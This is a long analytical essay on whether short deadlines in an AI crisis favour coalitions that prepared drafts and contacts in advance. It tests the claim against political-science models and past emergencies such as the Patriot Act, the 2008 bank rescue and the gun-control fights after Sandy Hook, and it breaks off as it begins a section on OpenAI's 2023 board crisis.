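# How short deadlines in an AI crisis favour coalitions organized beforehand

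## Why a short deadline could favour those already organized

People sometimes have to make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) within days or even hours, for example when someone leaks a model, an AI system breaks into a company's network, a board dismisses its chief executive, or a ministry gives a developer until Friday to accept its terms. Some people who work on AI policy think that, in such cases, those who already know one another and have a written proposal beat those who must first find allies and write one, and that their lead grows as the time available shrinks.

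Suppose a developer finds on a Monday that thieves have copied its strongest model, and a minister must decide by Friday what security every developer has to install. Five large companies have run a joint security group for two years, and the group has already drafted an order. Several hundred university laboratories and small firms, which the order would burden most, have never met. On Friday, the group's draft is the only one the minister has. The small firms might have written a better one within a month, but by then the order is in force.

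In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a Substack post for advocates worried about AI risk, gabsherm hypothesizes that a short deadline favours groups that are already organized. A memo urging AI groups to keep a crisis checklist starts from much the same idea. The post's evidence is three American laws that followed shocks: the surveillance law of 2001, the bank rescue of 2008 and a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. The 2022 law drew heavily on more than 80 recommendations that the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a federal advisory body, had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack came to light in 2020. That is decent evidence that early drafts get used, but not evidence about deadlines, because anyone who wanted to write a rival bill had more than a year. gabsherm also concedes that all three texts came out of relationships inside government, which makes them awkward precedents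 for advocates outside it.

### Threat, surprise and little time

The definition of a crisis that best fits such cases comes from the American political scientist Charles Hermann. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, Hermann (1969) called a situation a crisis when it threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, leaves them little time before the situation changes, and takes them by surprise. Some later writers dropped surprise from the definition. Boin and 't Hart (2007), in *The Crisis Approach*, use threat, time pressure and high uncertainty, so their definition includes disasters that everyone expected. Surprise is worth keeping when asking who wins, because it changes what a prepared text can achieve.

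Hermann treated the three features as scales forming a cube, and placed American foreign-policy decisions within it. He expected that in a crisis the highest officials would decide among themselves and ignore the usual procedures. With little new information, they would rely on analogies that only partly fit and on their existing opinions of whoever caused the crisis. President Truman first met his advisers about the North Korean attack on a Sunday evening in June 1950 and committed ground troops early that Friday.

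The forecast changes if the event is not a surprise. Officials who expected it probably have a contingency plan, and since they lack the time to weigh large alternatives, they carry it out with small alterations. By early April 1948, General Clay had proposed an airlift to Berlin. When Soviet forces began to stop traffic to the city on June 24, Clay called for flights to start the next day, and a month later the president agreed to continue them for as long as the blockade lasted.

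When a situation comes as a surprise but leaves more time to respond, Hermann thought, officials have a chance to promote ideas that nobody would support in normal conditions. His example is from 1947, when Britain told Washington without warning that it would stop its aid to Greece. Fifteen weeks of work followed, ending in the Marshall Plan.

Hermann's account counts against the claim that short deadlines favour coalitions organized beforehand, but less than it first appears to. In his account, old drafts do best when decision-makers foresaw the event or have months to respond, and his description of a true crisis does not mention shelved proposals. But he defines surprise by what the decision-makers expected, and a coalition outside that group may have expected the event for years. Contacts may also help a coalition more than any draft if a handful of top officials decide without the usual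 consultation, and a coalition can have either one without the other.

Hermann offered all of this as hypotheses. Margaret Hermann and Dayton (2014), in *Transboundary Crises Through the Eyes of Policymakers*, later studied 81 cross-border crises and found that policymakers' perceptions of urgency and surprise helped shape their decisions. That supports treating these situations as a distinct class, but it does not show who gains from them.

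### Policy windows and ideas that are lying around

The usual terms for this subject come from John Kingdon, who studied the US federal government and published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize the book as describing three separate streams: problems competing for attention, proposals that people in and around government develop, and the state of politics. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join the three and get a previously impossible change through.

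Attention shifts quickly, but a proposal can take years to develop because it has to circulate among specialists, draw objections and change until enough people can accept it. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2018) quotes Kingdon's line that when a window for major change opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Successful advocates therefore draft early and wait for a problem to attach the draft to. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that many such windows open, but most close before anyone can use them.

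The economist Milton Friedman had given his allies similar advice in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that only a crisis, real or perceived, brings real change, and that when one occurs, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He saw his circle's job as keeping alternatives alive until they could be adopted. The online post *Milton Friedman on the Import of Crises* (2023) reproduces the passage.

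But Friedman's remark is about which ideas win, so it doesn't address the claim about coalitions, which is about which people win. Anyone can pick up ideas that are lying around, including a newcomer who uses a draft that someone else wrote. Cairney reports that governments often import a policy that another country has already worked out, and so skip much of the slow work of developing one.

A policy window is also less definite than a deadline. It closes when attention drifts, on a date nobody knows beforehand, and if nothing has been done by then, matters mostly stay as they were. A deadline has a known date, and when it passes something changes, often for the worse. Kingdon's framework was also an account of how issues reach the agenda, and many issues that reach it go no further. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) treats that gap as a separate puzzle. The framework's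 popularity is weak evidence for it. DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, but they report the complaint that researchers use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on what they mean.

Cairney adds two limits that apply to emergencies. Some crises discredit the ruling ideas so thoroughly that the people who hold them lose their standing, and their years of networking then count for little. Decision-makers in a hurry also often choose something vague. A government that announces "stronger oversight of AI" has not yet adopted anyone's draft, and the contest over the details may run for months, slowly enough for newcomers to take part.

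### Fourteen days against one

Most of the mechanism is a matter of adding up days. Before it can win anything, a coalition has to find allies, agree a text with them, work out which law or contract gives someone the power to do what the text proposes, and get the text in front of that person. Say that these jobs take a newcomer three, five, four and two days:

3 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 14 days

A group that did all this last year needs only one day to update its text and make the call, which puts it thirteen days ahead of a newcomer. If the deadline is five days away, only the prepared group can put anything forward. If it is sixty days away, the same head start gives the prepared group only some early meetings, because the newcomer can also put something forward and still has 46 days to argue for it.

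The numbers are invented, and a determined newcomer could move faster than they assume. If its lawyers look for legal authority from the first day, while everyone else recruits and drafts, the total falls to ten days. If it also borrows a foreign text and adapts it in a day, the total falls to six. A five-day deadline would still exclude the newcomer, but it could compete if the decider granted one more day.

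The one-day figure for the prepared group is also somewhat doubtful, because it holds only if the event resembles the one the group prepared for. A draft order on stolen models would be little help if a chatbot had given thousands of people dangerous medical advice, and rewriting the order could take as long as starting afresh.

Organization may hardly matter when there are only hours to respond. According to a March 2026 report on AI crises by the London policy institute Chatham House, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers within a day in May 2017. An independent researcher had the skill to stop the spread that evening by buying a domain name, and needed neither a coalition nor a draft to do it.

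### When only one draft is ready

The only party with a text has an advantage even when the decider dislikes the text. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gives a standard model of how large that advantage is, based on local spending votes. A school board proposes a budget, and voters can only say yes or no. If they say no, spending goes to a level set in advance by law, which in many Oregon school districts was zero. That level is the fallback, meaning what happens if no proposal passes. The board is the agenda setter, the party whose proposal the decider must accept or reject.

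A version with one decider is enough to show the logic. It assumes the following:

- Every possible policy is a point on a single line, for instance from lax to strict.
- The decider prefers points closer to its own ideal and cares equally about misses on either side. (Romer and Rosenthal need less than this, only that a voter's satisfaction falls away on both sides of a peak. Symmetry keeps the arithmetic easy.)
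- The setter knows what the decider wants and makes one proposal, which nobody can amend.
- Neither side can move the fallback.

Let the decider's ideal be 4, the setter's ideal 9 and the fallback q. The decider accepts a proposal x if it lies no further from 4 than the fallback does:

|x − 4| ≤ |q − 4|

For a fallback below 4, that means anything from q to 8 − q. The setter wants to get as close to 9 as possible, so it proposes 8 − q, or 9 if 8 − q exceeds 9.

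With a fallback of 3, the decider will accept anything between 3 and 5, so the setter gets 5. Suppose a crisis then changes the fallback, so that doing nothing by Friday would lead to −1. That is five points from what the decider wants, so the decider will now accept anything up to 9. The setter proposes 9, its own ideal, and gets it, even though nobody's preferences changed and nobody was persuaded.

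| Fallback | What the decider will accept | Result with one draft, from the setter | Result with a rival draft at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 to 7 | 7 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 to 9 | 9 | 4 |
| −4 | −4 to 12 | 9 | 4 |

In the first three rows, the decider is exactly as well off as under the fallback, and the setter takes the whole gain from the agreement. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a worn-out bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one, although the old bridge's condition doesn't affect how big the new one should be. They also discuss sunset clauses, which end a measure on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If legislators cannot bear to lose a programme, the threat of it ending strengthens the agency that writes the renewal, even though reformers like these clauses as a check on agencies.

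The last column of the table matters most for the claim about coalitions. If the decider also has a rival draft at 4, the setter loses its advantage, however bad the fallback is. Even a rival draft further from the decider's ideal limits the setter. With the fallback at −1, a rival draft at 1, three points from that ideal, holds the setter to 7. Romer and Rosenthal trace the setter's power to "barriers to entry", the obstacles that keep other proposals from coming forward. A five-day deadline is such an obstacle, and the emergency that imposes it usually worsens the fallback as well. In the model, the advantage comes from being the only party ready, not from preparation itself, so if two opposed coalitions are both prepared, neither gets 9.

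Romer and Rosenthal left open what happens when several groups compete to be the agenda setter. Hirsch and Shotts (2015), in *Competitive Policy Development*, study a related question, with factions that each invest in the quality of their own proposals. Work on one proposal cannot improve another, so a decision-maker who wants a well-made policy may have to accept the politics of the faction that wrote it. This gives the faction agenda power without any legal right to set the agenda. Competition weakens that power, and weakens it most when the factions disagree sharply, because each then works harder on its proposal.

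The assumption that policies lie on a single line matters. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes one proposal after another in a policy space with many dimensions. There the setter gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback, so a crisis that worsens the fallback adds nothing to its power. An emergency bill with a hundred clauses has many dimensions. But a series of proposals takes time, and a decision due by Friday leaves room for only one or two. The take-it-or-leave-it model is therefore probably the better guide to short deadlines, at least when the dispute is over how much of one thing to have.

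### What else could produce the same winners

In the school-budget case, the setter's power comes from the law, since only the board may put a budget to the vote. Power in an AI crisis could also come from legal authority. Chatham House reviewed three global crises and found that authority tends to concentrate for a time and that existing mandates and forums come into heavier use, while new ones seldom appear from nothing. If a ministry with emergency powers wins with a text it wrote a year earlier, the win might be due to those powers, and a text written the night before might have done just as well.

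Money is harder to separate from organization, because it pays for organization. *Policy Development Monopolies*, by Hirsch and Shotts, models a world in which only one actor can write good proposals, and its two examples are a government agency and a well-funded interest group. On AI, gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists and hundreds of millions of dollars in political spending. If money pays for the staff who write the winning draft, then readiness did cause the result, but advice to get ready is not much use to people who cannot afford the staff.

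Decision-makers can protect themselves by building their own drafting staff, handing the decision to someone who leans the other way, or inviting competing drafts. *Ken Shotts* (MacBride 2014), an article about this research, describes the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in these terms. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, backed by the Pentagon's resources, recommended bombing and invasion. President Kennedy turned to a separate committee and to advisers who disagreed with the Chiefs, and settled on a blockade and diplomacy. Hermann dates the blockade order to a week after the first meeting. So even under a short deadline in a real crisis, the best-resourced advisers were not the only ones with a plan, partly because Kennedy had full legal authority to decide and looked for alternatives.

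Bargaining power works by changing the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter cannot change it, but in a real dispute a supplier can threaten to stop deliveries, staff can threaten to leave, and a government can threaten to cancel a contract. A party that can push the fallback from 3 to −1 gains four points with the same draft, regardless of when it wrote the draft. But a threat that many people must carry out together also takes organizing, some of which may have happened beforehand.

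Hindsight is another danger, as Geddes (1990) showed in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* with an example from development economics. Scholars had studied a few fast-growing economies, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all their governments tightly controlled labour, and concluded that this helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, repression seemed to account for more than half of the variation in growth (an r² of 0.56). Across the developing world, the r² was 0.07 and the slope was slightly reversed.

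Finding an old draft behind each famous emergency law is weak evidence that preparation helps. Ministries, companies and campaign groups write far more drafts than anyone adopts, so a search after the fact will turn one up behind almost any outcome. Testing whether preparation helps also requires cases where the prepared side lost and cases where somebody won although nobody was prepared.

### Five questions to put to every case

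1. **How long was the deadline?** The count runs from the moment the deciders learned of the problem to the moment the fallback would have taken effect. It matters whether anyone could have moved the date, since a deadline that the winner set is partly a sign of the winner's power.

2. **Who had contacts and a text beforehand?** These need separate answers, with evidence that dates from before the event. People who did well in a crisis have every reason to remember having been ready.

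3. **Whose option did the decider adopt?** The useful comparison is between the final text, the earlier draft and what the decider wanted all along. If the result sits at the decider's own ideal, the draft may have saved time without shifting anything.

4. **Did it last?** Diermeier and Fong (2008), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, model a legislature that can reopen what it has decided, and there the right to propose is worth less. A coalition that wins in five days and loses the point again in five months had a smaller victory than the first headlines suggested.

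5. **What else could explain it?** Legal authority, money and bargaining power are the obvious candidates. The test, which is always partly guesswork, is to imagine the same dispute with sixty days on the clock and ask whether the same side would have won.

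## Earlier emergencies: the Patriot Act, the 2008 bank rescue and studies of crisis networks

Two of gabsherm's three examples are the ones people usually cite when they argue for drafting laws in advance, but they are less clear evidence for preparation than they seem. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress took a little over six weeks to pass the Patriot Act, a surveillance law made largely of older proposals, but the people who controlled the votes did much to decide the outcome. In the autumn of 2008, Congress took two weeks to approve a $700 billion bank rescue. Treasury officials had been planning for one since the spring, but the Treasury dropped its main plan within six weeks of getting the money.

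### Surveillance powers in 45 days

The USA PATRIOT Act gave police and intelligence agencies wider powers to tap phones, follow internet traffic and demand records from businesses. It passed 45 days after the attacks, by Ward's count in *The USA PATRIOT Act*. Congress had no formal deadline, and the pressure to act quickly came from fear of a second attack. According to a Senate aide cited in Wong's *The Making of the USA PATRIOT Act I* (2005), Attorney General John Ashcroft used that fear to press Congress to pass the administration's proposals without debate or changes.

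Much of the text was older than the emergency. On September 13, two days after the attacks, the Senate attached a Combating Terrorism Act to a spending bill. The amendment covered wiretaps, research programmes and dangerous pathogens, and senators received the text thirty minutes before a debate that lasted about half an hour. Wong reports that earlier commissions had recommended most of its provisions and that law enforcement officials had asked for them for years. Senator Jon Kyl, one of the sponsors, told colleagues that some came from a bill the Senate had passed a year and a half earlier. Wong puts the share at "nearly half", but Kyl's speech is the only evidence for that figure and doesn't support it. Kyl was also describing the September 13 amendment, not the final Act.

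One of the older ideas concerned pen registers, devices that record the numbers someone dials. Until 2001 a court could authorize one only within its own district, and the law described them in terms of telephone lines. Kyl and Senator Charles Schumer had proposed nationwide orders in a February 2000 bill that did not become law. Both then backed the September 13 amendment, which made the orders valid across the country and extended them to email and web traffic. The Patriot Act made the same changes.

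The critics were organized too. The American Civil Liberties Union had fought surveillance laws for decades, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had published an analysis of the Senate amendment by September 19. On September 20, nine days after the attacks, more than 150 organizations from the left and right issued a joint statement called *In Defense of Freedom*. They had agreed on a text quickly, but it was a list of principles asking Congress to deliberate calmly and protect constitutional rights, so a sympathetic member could not have put it to a vote as a bill.

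They had few chances to argue their case in public. Wong counts two hearings, one on September 25 at which Ashcroft answered questions and one on October 3 about civil liberties. Four Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee wrote to their chairman to object to the rush. Senate leaders limited floor debate to four hours and allowed only three amendments, all from Senator Russ Feingold, and all three failed.

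The critics came closest in the House. On October 3 the Judiciary Committee voted 36 to 0 for a milder bill, under which most of the new surveillance powers would expire after two years. The House leadership set that bill aside and on October 12 brought up a text much closer to the Senate's. *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005), a law professor's article for History News Network, says that most House Democrats had no copy until shortly before the vote. Both bills were finished drafts. The milder one lost, despite unanimous committee support, because House leaders chose which text members would vote on, and they could have done the same with a sixty-day deadline.

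The critics did get an expiry date. The administration had wanted permanent powers, but the final Act set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire on December 31, 2005, unless Congress renewed them. After two short extensions, Congress renewed them on March 9, 2006, and made fourteen of the sixteen permanent. By then the government had years of experience with the powers, but *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society* describes a renewal debate in "virtually complete darkness", in which the administration insisted on keeping everything and supplied almost none of the details needed to judge it. Romer and Rosenthal's suspicion that a sunset clause can strengthen the agency seeking renewal looks right for 2006.

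An expiry date seems to help whoever is ready when it arrives, and in 2015 that included critics of the Patriot Act. Congress had never made two of the act's provisions permanent, though it had extended them several times. They covered roving wiretaps in intelligence cases and orders for business records. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using the business-records provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Critics in Congress wrote a reform bill that autumn and kept revising it. The two provisions lapsed on June 1, 2015, and the next day Congress restored them in a law that ended the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on terms.

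Officials would probably fill an emergency AI law with powers they already wanted, as they did with the Patriot Act. The Act is much weaker evidence that speed keeps out groups that haven't prepared. Within nine days, people on both sides had contacts and some kind of text. Most members of Congress wanted a tough law anyway, so the drafts may have saved them time without much changing what they passed.

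### The Treasury memo and the bank rescue

One of the people who wrote the 2008 rescue plan published an account of it. In mid-March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed over a weekend. Swagel (2009), then a senior Treasury economist, recalls concluding that the department "had better get to work on contingency plans". He and a colleague, Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo and took it through more than a dozen versions with officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. They called it "Break the Glass", after a fire alarm. According to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, they and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson took it to the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, in April.

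The memo set out four ways to help banks that had lost too much on bad mortgages:

- buy the bad assets from them;
- leave the assets with the banks and insure them;
- buy shares in the banks themselves;
- refinance risky mortgages into loans that the government guaranteed.

Swagel and Kashkari imagined a $500 billion fund, compared with an outside estimate that American financial institutions would lose $250 billion. They had good contacts and a plan, but no authority to carry it out. Every option needed a vote in Congress, and with the economy still growing they saw no chance of winning one. Paulson and Bernanke could ask for such a fund only if they announced that the financial system was close to collapse, and Swagel and Kashkari worried that by then it would be too late.

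Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on Monday, September 15, 2008, and the Fed rescued the insurer AIG the next day. Investors pulled about $200 billion out of money market funds in two weeks. On Wednesday night Treasury staff reviewed much the same options they had considered in the spring, and on Thursday Paulson and Bernanke told congressional leaders how bad things were. On Saturday the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill that would have let the Treasury secretary spend $700 billion on mortgage-related assets, on terms he set, and barred any court from reviewing his decisions.

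Congress had one draft and a terrible fallback, yet it gave the Treasury less than the agenda-setter model predicts. Its negotiators added a special inspector general, an oversight panel and limits on executive pay, and required that the government receive warrants (rights to buy a company's shares later at a fixed price). The House still voted the bill down on September 29. The S&P 500 share index fell almost 9% that day, and on October 3 the House passed an amended version, which President Bush signed immediately. The second vote fits the model better than the first, since members had just seen what happened when they rejected the bill. Swagel maintains that the core of the Treasury's three-page proposal survived the negotiations. The Treasury still got broad authority over $700 billion, although Congress released the money in stages.

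In the first full week of October, a standard measure of distrust between banks rose from around 2.5 percentage points to nearly 3.5. Paulson then decided to buy shares in banks instead of their bad mortgages. When the government buys new shares, the whole payment adds to the bank's cushion against losses, whereas buying an asset at a fair price only swaps the asset for cash and leaves the cushion the same size. Swagel argues that asset purchases would have added to the cushion too, because the announcement alone raised the assets' prices, but agrees that shares did more for each dollar spent.

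Even here the preparation was patchy. Treasury staff had worked for some time on a scheme in which the government would match whatever private investors put into a bank. By October private investors were offering either nothing or terms that banks would not take, so the scheme was useless. On Thursday, October 9, the staff were "not far past the starting line" on a government-only investment. They drew up the terms with bank regulators and outside lawyers by Monday, October 13, when the heads of the nine largest American banks came to the Treasury and accepted them.

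The banks did well out of the 2008 rescue because they could refuse the money, not because they were better prepared. American law gave the government no power to force its money on a healthy bank, so the Treasury had to offer terms that banks would be foolish to refuse. It asked for 5% a year for the first five years, less than the investor Warren Buffett had just got from Goldman Sachs. The banks would have had about as much bargaining power if the Treasury had written the terms months earlier, in April.

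On November 12 Paulson called off the asset purchases. The auctions had been nearly ready since late October, but at the pace Swagel expected, spending the money might have taken two years or more, and the Treasury wanted to keep some in reserve for further collapses.

Whether the prepared option won depends on how that option is defined. The April list included buying bank shares, and even the three-page bill allowed this, because "mortgage-related assets" could include shares in companies that made mortgage loans. But the list's four options covered most of what a government can do for a failing bank, so the memo would look just as far-sighted if the Treasury had ended up insuring assets or refinancing mortgages. The list also lacked a federal guarantee of new bank debt, one of the measures that mattered most in October. The Treasury and the FDIC, a bank regulator, began to discuss that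 guarantee only in the week before they announced it.

Congress voted for a plan to buy assets, but the Treasury abandoned it and bought bank shares instead. Swagel insists that this was no trick and that Paulson meant to buy assets, but he also says a proposal to buy shares would have won "zero votes" from House Republicans. Many academic economists had called for share purchases in late September. They had no part in the April memo and no bill of their own, yet within three weeks the government was doing what they had asked. Swagel thinks their calls helped to support the switch, although the markets probably had more influence.

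The Treasury had also spent months preparing a blueprint for reorganizing financial regulation. It published the blueprint on March 31, 2008, and some newspapers took it for a response to the Bear Stearns collapse. In September everyone at the Treasury agreed that it was the wrong time to propose it. People who cite the rescue as a triumph of early drafting do not usually mention the blueprint, and that is the problem with hindsight that Geddes described. The administration did get the power to take over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies. It had wanted stronger powers for their regulator for years, asked Congress for them on July 13, had them by July 30 and used them on September 7.

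A smaller dispute that autumn is closer to the original claim. The FDIC proposed that the government cover half of a lender's loss if a borrower defaulted after the lender had eased the mortgage terms. Swagel thought the money would go to lenders instead of homeowners. By his account, Elizabeth Warren, who chaired the panel overseeing the rescue, privately conceded the point but backed the plan in public because something had to be done about foreclosures and there seemed to be no other proposal. This is a rival's report of a private conversation, so it needs some caution. Her reported reasoning fits the model's prediction for a decision-maker with only one draft, but the decision belonged to the Treasury, which held the money, opposed the plan and did not adopt it.

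The wording of the law was the most durable part of the 2008 preparation, because it was broad enough to still apply when the plan changed. A government that prepared an equally broad emergency AI statute would give its officials the same freedom to change plans. But it would also be asking legislators to vote for one policy and accept another, which is a serious drawback if the powers concern who may train or run a model.

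### What it was worth to know Timothy Geithner

Contacts are harder to study than drafts because few people write them down, but share prices offer one way to study them. At about 3 p.m. on Friday, November 21, 2008, news leaked that Timothy Geithner, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, would be the next Treasury secretary. In *The value of connections in turbulent times*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2016) examined what then happened to the shares of financial firms whose executives Geithner knew.

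They started with 603 listed firms. Because the government rescued Citigroup that same weekend, they dropped the tenth of firms whose shares had moved most closely with Citigroup's. This left 545 firms and excluded the country's largest banks. They measured connections in three ways: meetings in Geithner's official diary, shared seats on the boards of charities and business groups, and a head office in New York City. For each firm they calculated an abnormal return, which is the actual change in its share price minus the change predicted from its usual relation to the stock market.

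| How the firm was connected | Connected firms, out of 545 | Extra abnormal return after the first full trading day | Extra abnormal return after ten trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings in Geithner's diary | 15 | 4.6 points | 15.7 points |
| Shared board seats | 9 | 2.6 points (could be chance) | 15.8 points |
| Head office in New York | 38 | 1.0 point (could be chance) | 11.0 points |

These are differences between averages, not adjusted for the firms' size, profits or debts. Acemoglu and colleagues summarize the gain as about 6% after the first full day and about 12% after ten.

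They also checked for the same pattern in cases where it should not appear. Connected firms did not gain reliably when the Fed helped to rescue Bear Stearns in March, when Congress struggled over the bank rescue, or when the Treasury bought shares in the big banks. Firms with ties to Lawrence Summers, Geithner's main rival for the job, showed no significant gain. When Paulson became the nominee in May 2006, a calm period, shares in Goldman Sachs, which he ran, fell slightly more than the market. An earlier study by other economists found that ties to Vice President Dick Cheney were worth nothing.

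In January 2009 the Senate Finance Committee disclosed that Geithner had failed to pay more than $34,000 in taxes, and for a few days his appointment looked doubtful. Over four trading days, the stocks of firms that had met Geithner did 7.9 percentage points worse than those of other firms. But the effect weakens when Acemoglu and colleagues control for other features of the firms, and many of the estimates with those controls could be due to chance.

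They think an official who must act at once turns to existing contacts for both ideas and staff. They consider bribery or hopes of a future job implausible in Geithner's case. Their explanation is close to what advocates of early organizing say about contacts. But the result rests on 15 firms by one measure and 9 by another, and it reflects what investors expected Geithner to do, not what he did. They do cite a separate study in which firms with ties to Congress were more likely to receive rescue money and later performed worse than the rest.

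An AI crisis could easily produce the same conditions, with one official holding wide discretion and a few companies whose executives that official knows well. But the Geithner result can't show that contacts matter more as deadlines get shorter, because investors were anticipating years of decisions. It also can't fully separate the effect of contacts from that of position. Geithner knew these executives because regulating finance in New York meant meeting them, and the head of an AI safety institute will know the leading developers for the same reason, whether or not they have organized anything.

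### Strangers at a wildfire

A large wildfire forces people from federal agencies, county offices and local fire departments to start working together within hours. Nowell and Steelman (2015), in *Communication under Fire*, mapped who communicated with whom at three such fires on the edges of towns in the western United States, and compared this with how well each pair had known each other before the fire. Pairs who already knew each other talked more and reported fewer problems. Prior acquaintance shaped the network more than belonging to the same kind of organization or having the same job.

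They found that people who had similar roles but had never met reported the most trouble communicating, more even than strangers with quite different jobs. *Communication Under Fire* (2016), the Northwest Fire Science Consortium's summary for fire managers, suggests that people with matching roles assume too much about what the other person knows and intends. Two security teams at rival AI developers could easily make the same mistake if each assumed that the other meant the same thing by "contained".

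Nowell, Steelman and McCaffrey, in *Relational Risk Assessment and Management*, then studied 21 fires from the summer of 2013. They identified 885 people who had taken part in the response, and 511 answered their survey. They had also interviewed 24 veteran fire managers and used the interviews to list twelve warning signs, including turf battles, old grudges and hostility to outsiders. People rated every part of the response lower where those signs were present. Some of the signs, though, reflected a severe fire that politicians were watching, so the fire itself may explain part of the link.

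Responders often had clear views about whom they trusted as a go-between, but those people frequently did not get the job. The visiting teams that managed the fires also rated the response more highly than local agencies did, which is a reason to be careful with any study in which participants rate their own work.

The fire studies apply best to the first hours of an AI incident, when several companies and a government have to share technical facts and stop something. Knowing people in advance probably does help then. The studies are much weaker evidence about a fight over rules or contracts, because everyone at a wildfire wants the fire out, and Nowell and Steelman measured how well people communicated, not whose plan prevailed.

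### Groups in a hurry

Time pressure also changes how groups treat dissent. Deadlines tend to raise what the psychologist Arie Kruglanski calls the need for closure, the wish for almost any definite answer. In 1991 Kruglanski and Donna Webster reported a field experiment with Israeli scout groups choosing a site for a work camp. A member briefed by the researchers argued for an unpopular site, and the others judged this dissenter more harshly when the objection came close to the deadline.

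In 1999 Eraldo De Grada, Kruglanski and colleagues studied groups that had to negotiate a decision. When the need for closure was high, members pressed one another harder to conform and took less equal shares in the discussion. In 2003 Antonio Pierro and colleagues put some groups under time pressure but not others, and mapped their conversations. The hurried groups were more centralized. Their conversation passed mainly through a few members, whom the rest saw as having the most influence over the decision.

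This is a second way short deadlines could favour coalitions, apart from the number of days available. If a hurried group listens to its central members and punishes dissent, a coalition with a friend at the centre gains even if its draft is no better than anyone else's, and a newcomer with a good objection is worse off arriving later. But the central member might equally be the chair or the most forceful talker, with no coalition behind them. The experiments involved small groups with little at stake and nobody lobbying from outside, so they are weak evidence about how a cabinet or a company board would behave. A leader can also encourage dissent, as Kennedy did during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

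### Shocks that changed little

A shock often leads to no decision at all, although the argument so far assumes that it does. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, visible harms that draw wide attention to a problem. His 1997 book *After Disaster* compared congressional testimony after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes had a standing community of scientists and engineers, who used each new one to argue for safer building and better research. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and hearings after them dealt mostly with relief for the victims. Nuclear power had two organized camps, which mainly fought each other after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

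The contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes is good evidence for organizing early, and the nuclear case fits the point that two prepared sides can cancel each other out. These arguments ran for months or years, so none of this evidence is about short deadlines. Birkland later became even more pessimistic, concluding that many official reports on the "lessons" of a disaster exist mainly to prove that somebody has done something.

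International nuclear rules developed just as unevenly. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, governments took five months to agree on two binding treaties, one on warning other countries and one on helping them. They worked through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already had the experts and lawyers and included the Soviet Union as a member. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating, and the IAEA had decades more experience by then, but its members agreed only on a non-binding plan. A ready institution may have been necessary in 1986, but it wasn't enough to produce binding rules after Fukushima.

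The hardest case for the claim is American gun control after December 14, 2012, when a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Advocates of stricter laws had been organizing for decades through the Brady Campaign, and a newer group, Mayors Against Illegal Guns, had money and the support of hundreds of city governments. They also had legislative texts to draw on, including Congress's 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons, which had expired under a sunset clause in 2004 and could be revived. The president backed them, and in polls about nine in ten Americans favoured background checks on all gun buyers.

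On April 17, 2013, four months after the shooting, a compromise on background checks won 54 votes in the Senate, where it needed 60. The weapons ban won 40. Opponents were at least as well organized, and the National Rifle Association could mobilize voters who cared about little else. More important for the comparison with 2008, defeating the bill made nothing worse for the senators who voted no, because it left in place the existing law they wanted. In the agenda-setter model, a decider whose ideal outcome is the fallback rejects every other proposal, however well drafted.

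New York had passed a strict gun law by January 15, about a month after the shooting. Governor Andrew Cuomo wanted one, legislative leaders agreed, and Cuomo waived the usual three-day wait before a vote. The shock and the ideas were the same as in Washington, but no minority of New York legislators could block the bill. Congress did not pass a significant gun law until June 2022, a month after another school massacre, in Uvalde, Texas, and that law was much more modest than what advocates had wanted in 2013.

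A bill proposed after an AI disaster could fail, as gun control legislation did in Congress after Sandy Hook, if the companies and legislators able to block it are content with no bill. A coalition might then lose even with public support, the president's backing and a finished draft. A short deadline would help the coalition only if those opponents would be worse off if the date passed without a bill.

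## OpenAI's board and the five days of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night, Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. Those directors had legal authority and a long written case, and they had chosen the day, so their defeat complicates the claim that whoever prepares first wins a short crisis.

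Much of the detail about those five days comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Several people at the centre of the crisis gave evidence under oath in 2025 and 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that on May 18, 2026, the jury decided Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims. The court did not rule on whether Altman deserved to lose his job.

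### A year of waiting and a 52-page memo

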